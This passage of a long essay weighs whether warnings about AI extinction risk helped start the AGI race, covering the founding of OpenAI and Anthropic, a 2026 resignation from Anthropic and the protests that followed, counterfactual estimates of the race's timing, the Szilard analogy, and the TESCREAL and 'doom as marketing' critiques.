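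They also disagree about motives. Ngo thinks the attraction of money, prestige and influence led people to accept weak arguments for working at AI companies. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano and Hilton both left OpenAI to work on alignment theory at a small nonprofit, an unlikely choice for someone seeking status. Irving, who later joined the British government's AI Security Institute, has written that safety work inside companies also speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

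### Anthropic as a racing company in 2026

In his history, Ngo complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier. Jacob Coxon did so within weeks, on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

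Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Altman had reasoned in much the same way about Google in his 2015 email to Musk. Coxon called the gamble hubristic and wanted laboratories to agree to slow down, perhaps with a temporary ban on making models more capable.

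*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. He later clarified that he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future ones that could repeatedly improve themselves, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Hubinger had a professional reason to defend his employer, so his agreement is better evidence of what Anthropic's researchers believe than an outsider's accusation.

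On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the "MisAnthropic Statement". Its signers object that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first" (quoted in Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The statement was deliberately timed for the day before Anthropic began selling shares to the public. The sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed the statement, according to the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, 2026).

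The signers did not all have the same reasons. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included Nobel and Turing prize winners, but also Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and Beff Jezos, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. Jezos is unlikely to object to speed itself. The statement shows that people with very different views distrust Anthropic's claim to be the safe company, but not that they all think it should slow down.

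The critics' most concrete evidence is that Anthropic broke a promise. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the company's original policy as a pledge to stop building if its models' abilities outstripped its power to control them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other companies did not. This is what one would expect if competition wears down good intentions, though Anthropic could answer that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would continue without it.

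Anthropic's leaders say they want everyone to slow down together. Amodei and Kaplan were among more than 1,000 AI workers who backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. By late July, 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked for Anthropic. The proposal resembles Hedley's coalition of 2017, except that by 2026 the laboratories had far more money at stake and Amodei was running one of the leading ones.

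On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that pauses releases gives up revenue and may ease the pressure on competitors. The pause alone does not stop it from training stronger models or using them to speed up its own research, which is the part of the race that most worried Coxon and Hubinger.

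## The view that the race would have come anyway

Even if Musk, Altman and Amodei all acted on the warnings, the warnings may have made little difference. Many companies had good reasons, unrelated to Bostrom or Yudkowsky, to build better AI. On this view, some of them would eventually have raced towards AGI without the warnings.

People who argue about this often treat three questions as one: whether anyone would have seriously tried to build AGI, when they would have started, and how many rivals would have taken part and how they would have viewed the danger. The warnings might, for example, have changed which companies joined the race without changing when it began.

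### What was already driving AI forward

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs, with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting its internal numbers. Its five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Many researchers had given up on neural networks, and the size of the win changed their minds.

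The three men trained it in under a week on two graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games and sold for about $500 each. Gamers had paid for years of improvements to these cards, and since 2007 Nvidia had offered software that let scientists use them for other calculations. AI researchers therefore got cheap, powerful hardware from an industry that wasn't trying to build AGI.

That December the three auctioned their new company. Google won with a bid of $44 million, beating Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and DeepMind. Google had already started an AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2011. Facebook opened one in December 2013 under the French computer scientist Yann LeCun, and in May 2014 Baidu hired Andrew Ng, one of Google Brain's founders, to run its research. All this happened before *Superintelligence* came out. LeCun and Ng dismissed the book's central fear, and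 in 2015 Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and nearly every other large language model. Earlier language programs read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer can learn from all the words of a passage at once, which suits graphics processors because they do thousands of small calculations side by side. The inventors tested it on translation, which Google already offered to hundreds of millions of people.

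A month later the Chinese government published a plan for a domestic AI industry worth a trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, by 2030. The commercial rewards elsewhere were just as obvious. Google's search advertising brought in about $162 billion in 2022, so even a slightly better understanding of what people were asking for, or any chance of taking Google's customers, was worth a great deal.

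Not all of these causes are independent of the companies that the warnings may have helped. China's plan came out two months after AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat the world's top-ranked player in China, so DeepMind may have had some influence on it. But there is no sign that the warnings contributed to the 2012 breakthrough, cheap graphics cards or the transformer. These three supplied much of what OpenAI needed to build GPT-3, though it also needed a lot of money and a willingness to spend it on an untested idea.

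### People who wanted AGI without the warnings

Ray Kurzweil, whose book had inspired Shane Legg, predicted in 1999 that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. He looked forward to it, and in December 2012 he joined Google to work on machines that understand language.

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has said that since his teens he has wanted to build a machine cleverer than himself and then retire. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter published a type of neural network with a long memory, which Google and Apple later used for speech recognition. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, did his doctorate at the Swiss institute Schmidhuber helped run, so even DeepMind had roots outside Yudkowsky's circle.

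Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", ran a startup in the late 1990s that tried to build a thinking machine. He later worked with Yudkowsky's institute for a time, but in 2010 he publicly rejected its argument that an AGI would probably kill everyone unless its builders had first proved it safe.

Musk might have become involved anyway. He has recalled that as a student, some twenty years before *Superintelligence*, he listed AI among five things that would most affect humanity's future. People tend to remember themselves flatteringly, but chess computers, science fiction and introductory philosophy courses had made thinking machines familiar to anyone likely to start a technology company.

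None of this produced a leading AGI laboratory by itself. Goertzel never had the money to test his ideas on a large scale, and Kurzweil worked on products inside a company with other priorities. Many people wanted AGI, but few of them could raise hundreds of millions of dollars for it.

### Why a small group could still have mattered

Until about 2020 most AI researchers avoided talking about AGI, and few investors took it seriously. The people who did take it seriously did a small share of all AI research but a much larger share of the research aimed at AGI. They also had a reason to spend heavily on a general model before it could earn any money, whereas a company that only wanted better translation could stop once its translations were good enough.

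Google is the best evidence for this reply. It had invented the transformer and had far more money and computers than OpenAI, but OpenAI built GPT-3 first. Google then kept its chatbot LaMDA in testing until ChatGPT pressured it to release a chatbot to the public.

The sizes of successive language models give some idea of how far behind everyone else was:

| Date | Model | Builder | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
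| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 0.34 billion |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

In the table, the size of the largest model built outside OpenAI grew fiftyfold in 16 months. If Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had kept up that pace, one of them would have built a model the size of GPT-3 around the end of 2020, about half a year after OpenAI did.

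That is probably too optimistic about the others. They had all seen GPT-2, and Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI, so their pace was partly a response to OpenAI's. Each tenfold increase also costs far more than the last, and a manager who did not expect AGI might have refused to pay for the next one. Once GPT-3 existed, copying it was less risky for rivals. Huawei announced a Chinese model with 200 billion parameters in April 2021, and Meta released a model the size of GPT-3 in May 2022.

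A technology that works can also go neglected for years if nobody is excited about it. Investment in solar power, for example, slumped in the 1980s after oil became cheap.

AI companies also led to the founding of other AI companies. Musk and Altman started OpenAI to counter Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If DeepMind had never existed, OpenAI and Anthropic might not have either. Asking only whether each company was replaceable leaves out this effect.

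But the technology could leave Google in other ways. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight inventors, left in 2021 with his colleague Daniel De Freitas after the company declined to release a chatbot they had worked on. They founded Character.AI and opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Ordinary professional frustration was enough for them to get around Google's caution, though by then GPT-3 had made investors much more willing to fund a company like theirs.

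### How many years did the warnings save or cost?

*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) contains the best-known judgement that the effect was large. It explains why the organisation behind LessWrong was closing a shared office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk. In a message from 26 January 2023, Oliver Habryka wrote that his community had played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He was referring to people interested in alignment, LessWrong's readers and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He felt that "we had a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines".

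Ben Pace helped write the announcement and gave his own reasons for closing the office, but Habryka wrote the sentence about timelines. The economist Tyler Cowen credited that sentence to both men in *EA, AI, and the rationality community* on Marginal Revolution. He took it as a compliment to the movement, whose influence he thought remarkable.

Habryka had given some of his reasoning in an earlier message, from October 2022. He wrote that people who worried about AGI had been responsible for much of the progress towards it, and seemed to be better at AI research than the average researcher. He recognised that his community attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas, and that they might have excelled at AI research without hearing a warning. He thought this explanation somewhat less likely, but did not say why.

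He was accusing his own side, which makes him more believable than a rival. But people overestimate the importance of groups they belong to, even when they are ashamed of them. He wrote the January message soon after the collapse of FTX, a major funder of effective altruism, when he doubted much of what he had helped to build. He also said he was "quite uncertain" whether the world would be better without the three companies.

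He did not put a number on the effect in either message. Other people in and around his community have since tried:

- One guess is that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone like them, AI in 2025 would have been six months to a year behind where it was.
- Another is that effective altruists may have brought dangerous AGI forward by a couple of years.
- A third person expected a speed-up of about five years and was very angry about it.
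- Someone who thought AGI was not bound to arrive soon still gave only about a 3% chance that the community had sped it up by more than ten years.

These are all guesses, and they do not all assume the same change to history. Removing Bostrom and Yudkowsky is a smaller change than removing everyone they influenced.

The falling price of computing limits how long the race could have been delayed. Outsiders have estimated that training GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same training would cost about $150,000 ten years later, which a university department or a rich hobbyist could afford. Somebody would very probably have tried it by then. If the overhang argument is right, a late starter would also catch up quickly, so a ten-year head start might bring AGI forward by less than four years.

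Sebastian Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. He knows DeepMind especially well, having spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis for his book, according to CFR, the think tank where he works. Mallaby writes that the rivalry between America and China made it almost impossible to stop American companies from competing, though a LessWrong reviewer of the book wasn't sure whether this was his own view or Hassabis's. The reviewer was unconvinced, and answered that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while they were more hostile to each other than America and China are now. Mallaby himself also describes Musk and Altman setting off a race for reasons that had nothing to do with China.

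The reviewer has the stronger argument here. China may explain why the race became hard to stop, but the 2015 emails are about Google. Even without China, though, profit would have given companies a reason to compete.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers here are invented, and serve only to show how the answer depends on the assumptions. Suppose OpenAI had never existed. Let p be the chance that some other company would soon have taken its place, and d the number of years by which that company would have lagged behind. If no substitute appeared, suppose that AI would have reached the same point six years late, once computing was cheap enough for almost anyone to try. Then:

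Expected speed-up from OpenAI = p × d + (1 − p) × 6

| Chance of a substitute | It lags by 1 year | It lags by 2 years | It lags by 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 years | 2.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 70% | 2.5 years | 3.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 3.5 years | 4.0 years | 4.5 years |

With a one-year lag, each 10-percentage-point drop in the chance of a substitute adds half a year to the estimate. Lengthening the lag by a year adds 0.9 years if a substitute was 90% likely, but half a year if it was 50% likely.

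Even with a 90% chance that a substitute would have arrived within a year or so, the expected speed-up from OpenAI is a year and a half, because the other 10% involves such a long delay. Someone who is 90% sure may still say that OpenAI made hardly any difference. Two people can therefore agree that a race was very likely and disagree about how much OpenAI sped it up, depending on how they treat the remaining 10%.

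The table shows the effect of OpenAI, not of the warnings. The warnings' effect can be estimated by multiplying the figures by the chance that OpenAI would not have existed without them. A 50% chance would halve the figures, to between nine months and two and a quarter years. This is close to the common guess of a year or two, but different inputs could have produced almost any answer from a few weeks to several years. The calculation also leaves out DeepMind and Anthropic, and any time the warnings gained by making people more careful.

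### How many rivals, and what kind

Without the warnings, the race might have differed in more than its timing. The leading developers would probably have been Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu, along with a few startups founded by their former employees. Google and Microsoft had large businesses to protect, and Google had shown that such a company might hold back a chatbot for years, whereas OpenAI had no search business to put at risk. A race among large firms might have started later and more quietly, with language models spreading first as office software.

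Those firms would probably also have worried less about extinction. Facebook's laboratory gives some idea of their attitude. LeCun thought the fear was misplaced, and the company let others download many of its models. Engineers would still have fixed faults that annoyed customers, but they would have had less reason to ask whether a fault was an early sign of a machine pursuing its own goals.

The argument that the race was inevitable is therefore strongest when it claims only that companies would have built powerful general models at some point. It is weaker on when they would have done so, and weakest on which companies would have led and what their founders would have believed. But the early companies' influence may fade as others join. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book describes the race as "genuinely multipolar" by 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek had emerged as a serious competitor.

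### Szilard and the atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard also foresaw a dangerous technology years before it existed. In Britain in 1933, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If one neutron, a particle from the nucleus of an atom, could set off a reaction that released two more, each of those could set off another, and the energy released would grow explosively.

Szilard patented the idea in secret the following year. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, later commissioned Katja Grace to study what Szilard had achieved. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her findings, leaves open whether he wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, and notes that the patent did neither. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that he thought Szilard wanted the British authorities to take an interest and pay for research. They had little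 reason to, because nobody yet knew of a reaction that would work.

The missing piece was fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, which the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in uranium in December 1938. In the previous six years, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of the chain reaction. Once the news of fission was out, three more physicists, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer, thought of it independently within about a week, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). AI after 2012 looks similar. As soon as the ImageNet result was public, four companies were bidding for the researchers who produced it.

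Szilard asked other physicists not to publish anything that might help Germany build a bomb. He persuaded colleagues in America, Britain and Denmark, but Joliot-Curie's refusal alone was enough to undo much of that work. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie published a measurement suggesting that a chain reaction was possible, and a week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission. MIRI blames the publication for nuclear programmes in several countries.

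In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee, which first met on 21 October, according to the Nuclear Museum. OSTI, the US government's office for scientific information, calls his approval of uranium research "merely the first decision among many". But the Nuclear Museum, in another history, describes the letter as vital.

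The spending figures are evidence against this. Ord reports that the American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in its last three. Britain prompted the increase. A government committee there had concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent its report to Lyman Briggs, the head of the American programme, who filed it without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant then flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and persuaded influential Americans to act. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) concludes that the United States might well have built the bomb at about the same time without the letter. He adds that nobody can know what would have followed from changing one thing in the past.

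If he is right, a famous warning can reach the most powerful person in the country, prompt an official response and still hardly affect the timing. Altman's statement that Yudkowsky was "critical" to OpenAI could likewise be sincere but misleading, if Yudkowsky's warnings also had little effect on the timing.

*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that the scientists who pushed for the atomic bomb may have brought it forward by perhaps ten years. In its peak year the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of America's national income, an expense a government would have struggled to justify in peacetime. Many of the scientists believed they were racing Hitler, but Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme.

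The two conclusions are compatible, because Wellerstein's is about a history without one letter, and the essay's is about a history without the work of a whole group of scientists, some of them British. The same distinction applies to AI. Someone else might have done what Yudkowsky did, but replacing everyone who believed in AGI before 2020 would have been much harder.

Altman's email to Musk in May 2015 resembles Einstein's letter more than Bostrom's book does. Both were private appeals to a powerful man, and in both, fear of a rival was a reason to begin work. But Altman's rival was real, since DeepMind, which Google owned, was trying to build AGI.

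The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails in other ways. Ord points out that the world is not on the brink of total war, and that companies may take the role governments had in the 1940s. An unfinished atomic bomb was also useless, and only a government would buy a finished one. Language models could earn money long before they were close to AGI, so companies had a reason to keep improving them even if they feared no rival. A race in AI is therefore easier to explain without the warnings than the Manhattan Project is without the war.

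The state of the science supports the opposing view, that the warnings helped start the race. Physicists who read Joliot-Curie's paper in April 1939 could see that a chain reaction was probably possible. In 2015 nobody had comparable evidence that AGI was within reach, so a company that aimed to build it depended much more on people who already believed it was achievable.

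## The view that talk of extinction served the industry

Some critics think the warnings helped the race whether or not they were true. They make two separate claims. The first is that people who hope for superintelligence and people who fear it come from the same movement, which taught the technology industry to see AGI as inevitable and supremely important. The second is that AI companies talk about extinction to impress investors, distract the public from harm they are already doing, or win rules that would shut out rivals.

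The ideology claim assumes the believers are sincere, while most versions of the advertising claim assume they aren't. Proof that Altman or Amodei really fears extinction would therefore strengthen the ideology claim and weaken the advertising claim.

### Gebru and Torres on where the wish for AGI came from

On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wired published an essay by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics team. She argued that effective altruists and their rich backers were fuelling harmful AI research in the name of saving humanity.

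Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of the movement, then wrote a longer history of the wish to build AGI, which the journal First Monday published in 2024. They grouped seven sets of beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Believers in the first four look forward to technology that will radically improve humans or create superior minds. Rationalism is the outlook of the community around LessWrong. Longtermism, an offshoot of effective altruism, gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

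In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) traces the history back to eugenics. Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve humanity by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. A second wave of eugenics began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within one generation. Transhumanism links the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky belonged to the Extropian circle of the 1990s. Gebru and Torres see AGI as a continuation of the same project to create a superior being.

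Torres's 2023 Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, explained that people who hope a superintelligent machine will be the quickest route to utopia also fear that building it badly would be the quickest way to lose it. Bostrom's arithmetic shows how large that loss could seem. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 lives. The expected number of lives is then 10^50, so lowering the probability of extinction by one part in 10^20 would count for as much as saving 10^30 people. Anyone who accepts this calculation will think very little else matters.

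Torres calls the profit motive of Microsoft and Google "only part of the picture", and uses the beliefs to explain why companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind chose AGI as their goal. Gebru and Torres also object to that goal on engineering grounds. They argue that a machine meant to do everything has no defined use, so nobody can design tests to show what it is safe for.

The science journalist Adam Becker reached a similar view in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that the technology billionaires are "true believers" whose faith gives them "moral absolution", because they can get rich and believe they are saving the world by doing so. His example was Altman's suggestion that a good way to address climate change is to build a superintelligence and ask it for three things. Becker answered that the main obstacle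 is political, and that a machine could remove it only by taking over the world.

Company leaders also write as if AGI were inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines a 2024 essay in which Altman says that humanity worked out how to "melt sand", turn it into computer chips and end up with AI. This account makes AI seem to grow naturally out of raw earth and leaves out the companies and investors who chose to build it. Altman's 2015 email to Musk relied on the same assumption. If Altman had thought AI could be stopped, the same fear would have been a reason for regulation.

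### Whether shared origins prove a cause

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of this history. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but they agree that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections. An outsider needs to know these shared premises to follow the argument.

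Membership of the TESCREAL group predicts that a person will care about AGI, but not whether they will race to build it. Torres counts anybody linked to more than one of the seven beliefs as a TESCREAList, and the list of followers includes Yudkowsky, Andreessen, Altman and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Yudkowsky wants to ban frontier AI, while Andreessen wants to speed it up. Altman runs OpenAI, the company that started the rush, and Buterin has publicly attacked the case for racing.

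Brennan also points out that many people who work on AI have never heard of these beliefs, and that others worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Gebru and Torres say, however, that the ideologies can drive the race even if most people in it don't share them. That is reasonable, since a few founders and funders decide what a laboratory tries to build, but it means the case has to rest on evidence about those few people.

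Some of the evidence in Torres's essay is weak on this point. It cites Jaan Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind, but Tallinn missed the first round. It quotes Musk calling a paper by Bostrom probably the most important ever written, but he said it in 2022, seven years after OpenAI began. Torres also dates longtermism to the early 2010s, by which time Hassabis and Legg had founded DeepMind.

Stronger evidence comes from Legg's memory of Yudkowsky's early talk, and from Musk's and Altman's public praise for *Superintelligence* before they founded OpenAI. These facts support the claim that a small movement made AGI seem important to the people who built it. They support the claim about eugenics much less, because someone with no interest in breeding better humans could have written any of OpenAI's founding emails.

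Other critics reject the whole method. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, left-wing futurists who discussed the TESCREAL acronym on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), treat the theory as a conspiracy theory in an essay and say that each of the philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. The conspiracy charge is unfair in one respect, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky do fit most of the labels, and that observation doesn't depend on a secret plot. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the TESCREAL critics' own talk of apocalypse and salvation to early twentieth-century Christian debates. If ancestry were enough to discredit an idea, it would count against both sides.

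An idea can also persist without the group that first held it. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) distinguishes the general concept of AI safety from the version that critics attack, which takes a particular view of AGI's place in history. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon is working on safety, regardless of Bostrom's views about digital people.

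The ideology claim also depends on how much evidence for powerful AI existed when people came to believe in it. Becker told Hendrix in April 2025 that Altman was wrong to expect AGI within about four years, and that no science supported such claims. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. That doesn't make AGI inevitable, but someone who joins an AI company today can believe in AGI because of what AI has already done. Legg in 2010 and Musk in 2015 had far less evidence, so a movement's influence explains their choices better than it explains those of companies that entered the race after ChatGPT.

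It is also hard to blame the warnings in particular, because Gebru and Torres group hope and fear together, and hope alone might have been enough, as Ray Kurzweil's influence suggests. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres, suggests that fear makes believers want to develop AGI first. This fits Altman's email and the founding of Anthropic, but it fits Hassabis less well, since he began work on AGI when he had hardly any competitors.

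### Three ways in which fear might pay

The claim that warnings of extinction were advertising for AI got the most attention in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Three years earlier, the heads of the major AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Now Altman, Amodei and Musk were all calling for a slowdown, and many commentators asked what they had to gain.

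The simplest suggestion is that warnings of extinction impress investors and customers because they imply that AI is capable enough to do valuable work, such as handling a company's accounts. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a related point, treating promises of AGI as a commercial story. It notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can produce $100 billion in profits, and calls the current chatbots "brilliant marketing" for the idea that greater advances are coming soon.

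Share prices offer a rough test of whether the warnings worked as advertising. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article for The Intercept, acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the week of warnings. Advertising should have raised them, but stocks fall for many reasons, and Anthropic was not yet on the stock market. Investors still bought heavily when Anthropic sold shares in November. The warnings clearly hadn't frightened them off, but Anthropic's business gave them other reasons to buy. A better test would compare share prices in the hours after an unexpected warning, between companies that joined in and companies that didn't.

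Lennard thinks it hardly matters what executives privately believe, because talk of extinction is a "highly convenient" way to avoid discussing the harm AI already does. She finds the timing of the warnings suspicious, since they came just as schools were banning AI from classrooms and people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres.

Her examples can also be read as evidence that the distraction wasn't very effective, since opposition to data centres and classroom AI grew through years of warnings about extinction. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in 2025, in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. People who were shown headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. Reading headlines in a survey is very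 different from living through a news cycle, and politicians may be easier to distract than the public. Even so, the result is evidence against the assumption that one fear pushes out another.

The third theory is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to control them. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, describes how public alarm would lead to regulation, the leading laboratories would influence the details, and complying would become so expensive that new competitors couldn't afford it. If the law required $100 million of safety tests, for instance, Anthropic could pay for them with about an eighth of one per cent of what its share sale raised, but the expense would put most startups out of business.

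Musk called the alarm over Coxon's resignation a "psy op", a campaign of psychological manipulation, and said people had long been preparing for it. He was responding to Parker Thayer, a researcher who had noticed that AI safety campaigners' accounts spread Coxon's posts in the crucial first minutes. Many of the campaigners get money from organisations that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn fund, and both men have invested in Anthropic.

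The financial links are real, but people who share a cause and a funder would repost a message they agree with even if nobody had arranged it. Thayer also thought the aim was to "regulate AI into oblivion", which would destroy the value of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's shares. A plot to protect Anthropic would instead need rules that hurt its rivals more than Anthropic.

Musk is an unreliable source here because he owns a competing AI company, had been warning about AI since 2014, and called for a slowdown himself at about the same time. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to oppose regulation were promoting the story of a psy op. There are interested parties on both sides, since the groups warning about AI are also well funded, as Johnston concedes.

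Philip Ball comes closest to joining the two claims in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay in the November 2026 issue of Prospect. He argues that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things the rest of us can't understand. The myth makes their products seem powerful and their predictions authoritative, and Ball thinks they now believe it themselves. According to the subtitle, the AI industry itself imposed the story of extinction. But Ball also mentions Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which was published before OpenAI and Anthropic were founded. The industry didn't invent the story, but it did give it a much larger audience.

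### Alexander's reply

In October 2026, Alexander answered that all the stories of a plot were "clearly false". His reasons were that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders voiced the fear before they had companies to promote, and that such a plot would be foolish.

For the first, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and Alexander points out that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company.

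Alexander overstates Hinton's independence. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, just after saying that Hinton had quit a job at Google. But Hinton quit so that he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. People who wanted to raise the value of their shares would not behave like this.

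The survey is weaker evidence against the ideology claim. Academics with no financial stake in AI may still have absorbed the fear from Bostrom, Yudkowsky or the companies, instead of reaching their conclusions independently.

Alexander's second reason is the hardest to answer. Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, and Altman and Musk put their fears in writing before OpenAI existed, so none of them can have made the fear up in 2026 to sell shares. But early sincerity doesn't explain why a company repeats its warnings at a particular moment, since a person can believe something for years and still notice when it becomes useful.

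The events of that September mostly support Alexander on the third point. Dozens of members of Congress called for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. A company hoping for lenient rules that favoured it had taken an enormous risk. But companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, so this is the weakest of the three reasons.

### What a sincere belief can still do

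Alexander's reply refutes the claim that companies invented the danger as a sales pitch. It does not answer Lennard's argument, which does not depend on what executives believe. It also does not rule out regulatory capture by people who sincerely believe their own warnings. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI models. The next year OpenAI opposed a California safety bill aimed at developers of very expensive models, including OpenAI. Both positions suited the company, whether or not Altman was sincere.

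Sincere fear can also concentrate the industry, even if no one plans it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and give fewer people control of it. An early example is Sutskever's 2016 argument for more secrecy at OpenAI, which he made on safety grounds. Secrecy also protects a company from competitors.

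The media scholar David Karpf, a harsh critic of Yudkowsky, thinks the people giving these warnings are sincere. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he writes that the warnings are more than marketing hype, but that insiders' belief in them is no reason for anyone else to believe them. His view is compatible with nearly everything Alexander says about motives, but it also allows that these sincere people may be wrong and may have built an industry around their mistake.

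Sincere belief in the danger probably mattered most by helping the laboratories raise money and recruit, as in Anthropic's first funding round and OpenAI's first hires. The founders shared the fear of these backers and recruits rather than feigning it to attract them, which made their appeal more convincing than advertising would have been. The documented cases come from the years when the laboratories were small, so they are weak evidence about the much larger sums that arrived after ChatGPT, when investors could see customers and revenue.

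Alexander himself has defended a plan that shows how fear of AI can lead companies to build it faster. Under this "plan C", as Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the careful companies would build dangerous AI as quickly as they could, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Alexander wants to keep this option open, so he opposes SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that people who think their AI company is reckless should leave and tell the world why.

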